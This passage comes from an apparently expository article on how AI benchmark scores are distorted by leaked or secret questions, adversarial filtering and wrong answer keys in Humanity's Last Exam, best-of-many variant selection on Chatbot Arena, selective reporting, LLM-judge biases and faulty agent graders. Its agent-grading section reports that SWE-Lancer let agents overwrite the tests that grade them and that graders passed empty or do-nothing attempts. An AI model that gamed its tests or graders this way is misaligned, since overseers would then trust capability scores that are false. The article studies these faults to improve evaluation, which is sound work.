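OpenAI advises test authors to protect their files with passwords. It advises developers to filter out of their training data any document that contains a canary string, a unique marker that test authors put in their files so that they can be detected. Filtering misses a question that someone discusses elsewhere without including the string. A stricter solution is to keep the questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, has a public leaderboard but publishes only sample questions.

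Keeping test questions secret makes errors harder to find. Kearns points out that public benchmarks let other people reproduce and verify results. Outside researchers discovered many of the length cues in well-known benchmarks, and many of the shortcuts that let a model answer from the choices alone, because they could run the questions themselves.

Publishing test questions and keeping them private both have greater drawbacks when the test measures dangerous knowledge. If the questions are public, later models may have trained on them and look more dangerous than they are. Researchers have checked WMDP for this problem. If the questions are private, governments and the public have to trust the tester's answer key and choice of distractors. The tester is sometimes the developer, which may have to delay a release if the score is high, so outsiders have particular reason to look for errors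 that lower the score. Keeping questions secret from a developer is also difficult, because a tester who sends them through the company's own interface gives the company a copy.

A leaked question can also teach a model a dangerous fact. If the model can use that fact when someone asks in different words, the fact is as useful to an attacker as one from a textbook. But the model may have learned only which option to pick from a certain list, and then its correct answer is not evidence that it knows the fact. Asking for the fact in new words and without options helps to tell these cases apart.

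An independent body could keep the questions private, run the models and publish statistics such as models' accuracy when shown only the answer choices and the share of questions whose longest option is correct. Outsiders could then check for known faults without seeing the questions, but they would have no way to discover new faults.

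## Selection of questions, runs and results

A test can be free of leaked questions and still give a misleading score, because people choose which questions it contains, which run of a model counts and which results to publish. An error that comes from such a choice is a selection effect. (Some papers use "selection bias" for a model's preference for certain option letters, which is a different problem.)

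### Keeping the questions that models fail

Test writers who want a hard test often try each question on current models and keep only the ones the models get wrong. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process. A question with a short written answer passed only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all got it wrong, along with two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers chose from those that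 passed.

Keeping only the questions that certain models fail lowers those models' scores on the finished test. Suppose a model always gets 20 of 100 candidate questions right, gets another 20 right half the time and never gets the other 60 right. Its accuracy is 30%. The test writers run it once and keep the questions it fails, which are the 60 hard ones and about 10 of the uncertain ones. In a second run on those 70 questions, the model gets about 5 right, or 7%. An equally good model with unrelated strengths would still score 30%. Real models share many strengths, so a second model would usually score between 7% and 30%.

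| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | no | 8.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | no | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | no | 25.3% |

GPT-5's 17-point lead over o1 surely reflects a lot of real progress, but the filter accounts for some of the lead. Leaked questions might too, because the last three models came out after HLE did. The small OpenAI model o3-mini is a better clue to the size of the filter's effect, because it came out at about the same time as HLE and wasn't in the filter. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint on the test, gives o3-mini's accuracy as 13.4%, well above o1's. One model is weak evidence, and o3-mini may simply be better than o1 at the mathematics that makes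 up 41% of the test.

Before HLE, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raised this objection about earlier language tests. Ovcharov's filter pushed Claude Haiku 4.5's score below chance in the same way. WMDP's creators also filtered their questions against models, in their case to remove guessable ones.

Filtering lowers absolute scores and can change rankings, mainly between the models used for filtering and other models. To reveal the effect, test writers need to name the models used for filtering, as HLE's did, and also publish scores on a random sample of questions taken before filtering.

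### Why wrong answer keys pile up

A model that answers correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so a question with a wrong key looks hard and passes the filter. Let *e* be the share of candidate questions with wrong keys and *f* the share of sound questions that the models fail. If the models never happen to match a wrong key,

share of wrong keys after filtering = *e* ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

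Keeping only the questions that models fail raises a test's share of wrong answer keys, and more accurate models raise it further. If 5% of the keys are wrong at the start and the models fail every wrongly keyed question, the share rises to 9.5% when they fail half of the sound questions, 34% when they fail a tenth, and 72% when they fail one in fifty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this effect in image recognition, where the error rate rose relative to the paper's own prediction as the filter models became more accurate.

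Five percent is a realistic starting point. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets that nobody had filtered in this way. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts at HLE questions had wrong keys, that would be 3,500 of the 13,000 that reached human review, or 27%. (The real number could differ a good deal, since contributors could revise a question and try again.)

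Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were not well placed to catch errors, because they were not expected to verify every solution in full and could skip the check if it would take more than five minutes. Contributors could win up to $5,000 for a question, but only if the models tested on it failed.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, reviewed HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own literature-search agent and independent experts. It found that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it is probably a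 solid, and that studies of the Earth's noble gases don't count it. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

HLE's creators responded by having several experts review each biology, chemistry and health question. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question on which at least one expert dissented raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The creators argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. For the whole public test, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on a sample of 200 questions, so random error is about 5 points either way.

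The point about missed papers is a good reason to trust the 18% figure more than the 25% figure. The appeal to laboratory experience is a weak defense, because if outside experts can't check an answer, nobody can tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong. Even the 15.4% figure puts about 385 answers in doubt, and if all of those keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. The HLE team removed some errors through a bug bounty and announced HLE-Rolling, a version that it will keep correcting.

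In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The last two columns below cover only questions where the wording or the answer changed.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
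|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The gains on the whole test are about a quarter of the gains on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the test changed. Scores rose by 8 to 12 points, but the models' ranking on the whole test stayed the same. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

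These gains may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to cross-check answers and suggest repairs, so a mistake that the models share could have entered the new answer key. Most of the team works for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than the other models.

Errors in the answer key can change how models rank if they are common enough. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.5% of the whole test is flawed, but in virology 57 of the 100 questions were, and about 30 of those had the wrong answer in the key. Many of these were easy questions whose answers had probably been scrambled when someone copied them from a textbook's website. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all 100 virology questions and first on the sound ones. They also report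 that GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% in human sexuality once they dropped the flawed questions, but this can't be right, because at least 85 of the 100 questions would have to be flawed, and virology, the worst subject, had only 57.

Mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro also reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their questions, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). Printing an error rate beside the scores, based on an audit of a random sample of questions by people who don't know the official answers, would expose wrong answer keys.

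### The best of many runs

Anyone who runs several versions of a model and reports the highest score will tend to pick a version whose random error happened to be positive. For *N* equally good versions with independent, normally distributed errors,

expected best score = true score + *c* × standard error

where *c* is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 2 points, which is what a test of about 600 questions gives for a score of 55%, the best score is too high by this much:

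| Versions tested | *c* | Expected error of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

A developer with 27 versions, each with a true score of 55%, can therefore expect to report 59%. If a rival's model has a true score of 58% and gets one run with the same standard error, the 55% model scores higher about two times in three. The first 27 versions produce most of the inflation, since going from 27 to 50 adds only half a point.

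Picking the best-scoring version inflates the reported score only through errors that differ between versions. When all the versions answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't add to this effect.

The versions may also differ in true ability, in which case picking the best one makes sense. If true ability and random error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score among 27 versions will be about 5.7 points above the average. Half of that lead reflects true ability, and the other half disappears when somebody tests the chosen version again.

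### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of language models based on votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer. A statistical method turns the wins and losses into a score for each model, and models with higher scores are expected to win more often. Each model has its own votes, so the errors in the scores are largely independent.

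For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected sample battles between January and March 2025 and found that some developers were testing many unreleased model variants under false names. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see how Meta's 27 variants had scored, so they ran a small experiment. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the effect of picking the best of many variants, but the paper reports incompatible gains of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20.

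The operator, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The simulated gain depends on how much the scores vary, and LMArena says that Singh and colleagues chose the amount of variation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also says that the scores of the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could test variants under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

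LMArena is right about the simulation, and the inconsistent figures don't help Singh and colleagues' case. But the overlapping margins of error don't rebut the experiment, because choosing the highest score takes advantage of this random error, and gaining four places with an identical model is useful. The margins were about 21 points either way, which means a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high, which is twice LMArena's figure but far below 100. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclosed in the paper.

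Votes cast after a model's release reduce the selection error, but more slowly than LMArena implies. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes from after the release. If the operator pools those 2,000 votes with 3,000 earlier ones, 60% of the selection error remains. Counting only the new votes would remove it immediately.

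In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the leaderboard's operator said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator then added the publicly downloadable version.

Arena has since changed only some of its rules. As of October 2026, its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets a developer test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Pre-release scores count as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, but the policy doesn't specify how many. A developer that wants an early public listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

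Picking the best variant raises a model's score and can change its rank. On Arena, rank matters most because the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The effect on ranks would mostly cancel out if every developer tested the same number of variants, but some test more than others. Readers could roughly correct for the effect if each entry stated how many variants its developer had tested.

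### Which results developers publish

A release announcement usually includes a table comparing the new model's scores with those of its rivals. The developer chooses which results to include, so the table can mislead even if every score in it is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good, and on each of ten benchmarks the difference between their scores is random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one developer publishes only the five results that most favor its model, that model leads by 2.2 points on average and wins all five 62% of the time.

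Developers' choices about how to run a benchmark also change the scores. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts succeeds 83% of the time. Both figures are legitimate, but comparing one model's best of five with another's single attempt is not useful. Developers can also choose the prompt and the amount of reasoning, or compare their model with an older version of a rival. They can even combine scores from several of their own models in one table, in which case no single model has all the abilities shown. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

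It is much harder to show how common such selection is. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside testers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported, but differences in settings could explain the gap without any selection.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure the effect across many models. It places models and benchmarks on one common scale to estimate a model's ability from whichever tests the model has taken. The researchers made one estimate from nine benchmarks that leading developers report and another from ten that they don't. If developers favor tests on which their models do well, or train models for those tests, the first estimate should be higher. The researchers repeated the comparison with 20 different benchmarks as the reference point for the scale, and the difference was never statistically significant (*p*-values from 0.10 to 0.37).

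This is some evidence against a large, general distortion, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The study also counts a benchmark as reported if any leading developer has published a score on it even once, so the classification wouldn't change if a developer published a score for one model and then left out a bad score for the next. Detecting this would require comparing what each developer ran with what it published, and only the developers know what they ran.

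Audits can inherit developers' choices about which benchmarks to report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) picked benchmarks to check from five release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept the ones that at least two reports cited. This method filters out benchmarks that only one report cited, but it also misses any that all five left out.

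A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the lowest of 27 equally good runs would be about 4 points too low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, names selective testing and disclosure as a problem, along with claims such as "above human average" made without specifying which humans. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' recent reports with that standard and found that their practices varied considerably. This shows that selection would be hard to notice, but the paper didn't check whether the missing results were worse, so it doesn't show that selection happened.

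Leaving out benchmarks can change which model looks best overall without changing any published score. The choice of prompts and number of attempts changes both the scores and the models' ranking. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a template for testers to state their prompts, settings and comparison models, which would expose cases where models in the same table were tested differently. The template can't expose omitted tests. To reveal those, developers would have to publish the list of tests before running them and then report every result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends a milder version, in which developers state in advance what evidence would suggest that a model is riskier than expected, but can still change their minds.

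## Bias in automatic graders

Multiple-choice questions can be graded with an answer key, but grading essays, summaries and technical explanations takes judgment, and experts are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Any bias in the judge's grading then affects the scores.

### How an LLM judge works

In a pairwise comparison, the judge gets a question and two answers in one prompt and picks the better answer or, if the evaluator allows it, declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In single scoring, the judge gets one answer and grades it, for example from 1 to 10. The two methods can disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not pick the first when comparing the two.

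The order of the answers affects only pairwise comparisons. Answer length can affect both pairwise comparisons and single scoring, and so can using a judge from the same series of models as the one being graded. Single scores also depend on how strict the judge is, so those from different judges aren't directly comparable.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as graders on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. In one case, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. GPT-4 called GPT-3.5's answer more detailed and better when it came first, but preferred Vicuna's when the researchers swapped the order.

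GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found similar raw agreement for 21 judges, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of the gap they attribute to it, because if two random verdicts agree half the time, 85% agreement still gives a kappa of 0.70. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, so disagreement about ties probably accounts for much of the rest.

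### The order of the answers

Norman and colleagues also had the judges compare MT-Bench answers in both orders, with built-in reasoning switched off. Without position bias, each position would win half the time. The table shows how far some judges were from an even split.

| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 points |
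| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

Stronger models tend to have less position bias, but GPT-5.4 has more than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older.

As with multiple-choice questions, a balanced average can hide unstable answers. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost no overall preference for either position in the table, but *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, found that about 30% of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. The effect of order also depends on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, and order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes judges that always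 declared a tie between two identical plain answers but became sensitive to order when one answer displayed citations.

Running the same comparison again doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge in the table, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable.

### Length

An automatic grader's preference for long answers can greatly change a model's score, as it did in AlpacaEval, an early automatic ranking. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

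Their correction estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a regression for *p*, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = model effect + *b* × tanh(*d*) + instruction effect

Here *d* is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations, and *b* is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence counts for less than the one before. The corrected win rate is calculated from the fitted formula with the length term set to zero. For example, if *b* is 1 and a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than those of an equally good rival, the model wins 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

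The correction narrowed the baseline model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although that improvement could be chance (*p* = 0.07). The regression can't distinguish padding from useful information, so a model whose longer answers are better loses some credit for them.

Newer judges may be less influenced by length. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges, and below 0.005 for 17 of them. But with about 2,400 comparisons, random variation alone would usually produce larger correlations, so something in the calculation may be canceling the effect.

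Attempts to remove a length preference can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, which score answers during training. An older one favored long answers to mathematics problems. Several newer ones penalized length so much that they more often chose a wrong answer over a correct but wordy one.

### Family resemblance

A model used as a judge may give high marks to answers from its own model family because they are better, not because it is biased. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favored some other models, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the higher win rates reflected self-preference.

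*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates favoritism from answer quality. Models from four older open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, judged pairs of the families' answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No model judged its own text. Differences in answer quality distorted the obvious measure of bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. That measure made Qwen appear strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

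Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Each of the four judges supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by an average of 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Controlling for quality with human verdicts barely changed the result. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since the judges gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability they gave tokens of other text.

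Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop judge models from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding authorship removed only about 8% of this preference.

Other recent studies found little or no family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in any of three families, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern among leading judges. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged their own coding work against the other's. Both preferred GPT-5.5's work, and changing the judge moved the result by about 4% of the scale. The effect is well established for the four older families, but no single correction would suit every judge.

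### The MT-Bench reanalysis

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, tried to estimate all three biases at once from MT-Bench data. For pairwise comparisons, their model is

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *θ*A − *θ*B + *γ* + *λ*A − *λ*B + *β* × *L*

where *p* is the probability that answer A beats answer B. Each *θ* is a model's ability, *γ* is the advantage of being listed first, and each *λ* is the judge's extra preference for a model from its own family. *L* is the length difference in standard deviations. They fitted this together with a model of the single scores.

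| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval | Win rate between otherwise equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being listed first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
| Being one standard deviation longer | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | none given | 60% |

Katoch and colleagues treat all three effects as confirmed, but the table establishes only the length effect. The printed interval for position includes zero, which is compatible with no preference. The interval may be a misprint, since one centered on −0.165 would end near −0.076, making the effect significant. Even then, the direction would be surprising, because Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored the first answer far more often than the second.

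The same-family estimate is the largest, but it has no interval, and the data may not be able to support it. Katoch and colleagues describe the verdicts as GPT-4's, but they also report how much position preference varies "across judges", so it is unclear who else judged. If GPT-4 was the only judge, no number of comparisons can separate its preference for OpenAI models from those models' ability. Awuni and colleagues could separate the two because they had several judges.

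The rankings before and after correction have a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they order roughly one pair of models in ten differently. According to the results chart's caption, models affiliated with the judge's provider moved up the most. Removing favoritism should have moved them down, and the paper doesn't explain the contradiction. Its general argument, that collecting more verdicts doesn't remove a judge's bias, still holds.

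### Searching for unknown biases

A correction works only for biases that someone has already identified. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) automates the search for others. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse of two answers to add a feature that might bias the judge, while trying to keep the answer wrong. If the judge chooses the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation. The system then rewrites answers in another test, JudgeBench, to trigger each suspected bias, and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises. One bias it found was a preference for new or unusual information.

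The number of biases fell as the judges got larger:

| Judge | Biases found | Original error rate | Average error rate with a bias added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |

The biases Lai and colleagues added raised the largest judge's error rate the most, by 10.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the smallest. They nonetheless conclude that stronger judges are less affected by bias. The smallest judge was already close to guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

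The bias counts are a poor measure. Any change that increases errors counts as a bias, so a change with no real effect would qualify nearly half the time by chance. The counts also depend on the teacher. With the same Llama judge, one teacher found 29 biases and another found 9.

Many of these biases may really be a preference for longer answers. On another test, the rewrites raised the Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but shortening the rewritten answers to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. The shortening may also have removed the features that the rewrites added, so this result doesn't settle whether length caused the errors.

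Lai and colleagues also built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. They kept only items that fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, in both orders, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o errs in ordinary use.

Stronger judge models seem to agree better with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several judge models scored 72 research ideas. Qwen3.8-27B's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 and GPT-6 Astra's at 0.59, which is close to the correlation among the experts (0.57). On soundness, however, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

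### Grading what agents do

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as repairing software or changing a flight booking. A program usually checks the result, and it can be as wrong as a judge. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to catch two kinds of fault. The first is a task that can be solved without the ability it is supposed to test, or that is impossible even with it. The second is a grader that passes failed attempts or fails successful ones. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found task faults in seven and grader faults in seven.

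| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts irrelevant text and some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
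| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the test's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

An agent that does nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o on the airline tasks. It left the booking system unchanged, which was the correct outcome when a customer asked to change a ticket that couldn't be changed.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications that have known weaknesses. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database log without checking that the command had run, which inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. Another fault let agents contact a forbidden server directly instead of making the target application do it, and fixing that lowered success rates by 10 points. The 33% reduction in overestimation reported in the paper's summary is a drop of 33 percentage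 points, not a third of the error.

According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 of CVE-Bench included the repairs. But in February 2026, the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex still reported a score of 90% on version 1.0. The percentage alone doesn't show how much the faults contributed to that score.

Some graders do well when researchers check them. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested a rule-based biology grader on prepared right and wrong answers and found two bugs. Making the rules stricter on hedged or wordy answers then changed no scores. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests responses to cyberattacks, scores from LLM judges with a detailed rubric had a correlation of 0.96 with a human expert's and were slightly stricter. In *LabCompiler* (2026), expert and judge totals on laboratory protocols differed by less than 2 points, although totals can match even when individual grades don't.

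### Willingness and confident detail

Developers also use written answers to test for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes long-form questions about biological threats, with rubrics that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI used its own model, o1-preview, as the grader. It checked the grader against one trusted expert and adjusted the rubric, but the description of the test gives no figure for how well the grader and the expert agreed.

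Some answers are unusually hard to grade because only an expert, or sometimes only an experiment, can determine whether the details are right. A grader that can't check the details may instead reward a model for not refusing and for giving a confident, detailed answer, both of which anyone can see.

Suppose a model answers a share *w* of the questions, a share *c* of those answers is correct, and the grader accepts all the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

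graded score = *w* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

If one model answers 90% of the questions and gets half of those right, and another answers 50% and gets 90% of those right, both answer 45% of all the questions correctly. But with a grader that accepts 60% of wrong answers, the first scores 72% and the second 48%. A developer that removes a model's refusals before testing, to measure its full capability, could therefore see a large rise in score that comes mostly from wrong answers that the grader accepted.

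Experiments on harmless questions suggest this worry is realistic. All five of Fein and colleagues' reward models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer prefaced with doubt. When the correct answer expressed the doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, found that GPT-5.4-mini could replace an expert in grading answers written by people but not answers written by models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that skilled writing may make up for limited knowledge in open-ended tests. It also describes the opposite error, in which a correct answer fails a rigid rubric because it uses different units.

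A grader can check answers against a reference answer or a detailed rubric from an expert, but someone still has to verify its grading, and a single agreement figure can mislead. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions. An expert accepts 25 of the other 50 answers, and the grader accepts all 50. They agree on 75% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.5, close to the best that any judge achieved on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' study. Yet this grader can only recognize refusals. Measuring agreement only on the answered questions would reveal the problem.

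## Methods that reduce bias and what they cost

A remedy improves a test if it brings the score closer to the ability the test is meant to measure. A lower score doesn't prove that this has happened, because the remedy may have added a difficulty unrelated to the subject rather than removed a giveaway. Some good corrections raise scores, because the bias had pushed them below the model's actual ability.

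### Averaging over rotations

To average over rotations, an evaluator asks a question once in each of the *n* rotations of its options and records the probability of each letter. The evaluator then converts the letters back into options and averages:

average *P*(option) = (1 ÷ *n*) × sum of *P*(letter beside that option)

Rotation places each option in each position once, then selects the option with the highest average score. A preference for a position or letter therefore helps all the options about equally. A question with *n* options requires *n* requests. Using every possible order would take 24 requests for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten, so Zheng and colleagues treat rotation as the practical alternative.

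Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares averaged JEV's probabilities on WMDP-Cyber in this way, and accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.1%. Sending the same request four times in the same order gained only 0.5 points, which is within random error, so the benefit came from varying the order. On WMDP's biology questions, where JEV's answers were more stable, averaging gained only 0.5 points. If a model returns text without probabilities, the evaluator can take a majority vote over the four answers, which gained half as much as averaging on WMDP-Cyber.

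Rotating the answer options only for the questions on which the model is least confident takes fewer requests. If a share *c* of four-option questions gets all four rotations, the average is 1 + 3*c* requests per question. With the least confident 40% of WMDP-Cyber questions rotated, JEV reached 67.0% at 2.2 requests per question, capturing nearly all of the available gain. With the least confident 20%, it reached 65.9%. Rotating a random 40% gave 64.8%.

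The 67.1% score comes from asking each question four times and combining the answers, which works better than asking once. Someone who asks JEV once will still get the right answer about 63% of the time, as estimated by the plain average of the four accuracies. The combined score is more useful for finding out how much a model knows. Neither score corrects for clues in the wording of the options.

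### Estimating the letter preference

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, rotates only a small sample of the questions. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

observed(letter) ∝ preference(letter) × belief(option beside it)

The evaluator rotates the options in, say, 5% of the questions and computes for each one

preference(letter) ∝ exp[ average of ln observed(letter) over the rotations ]

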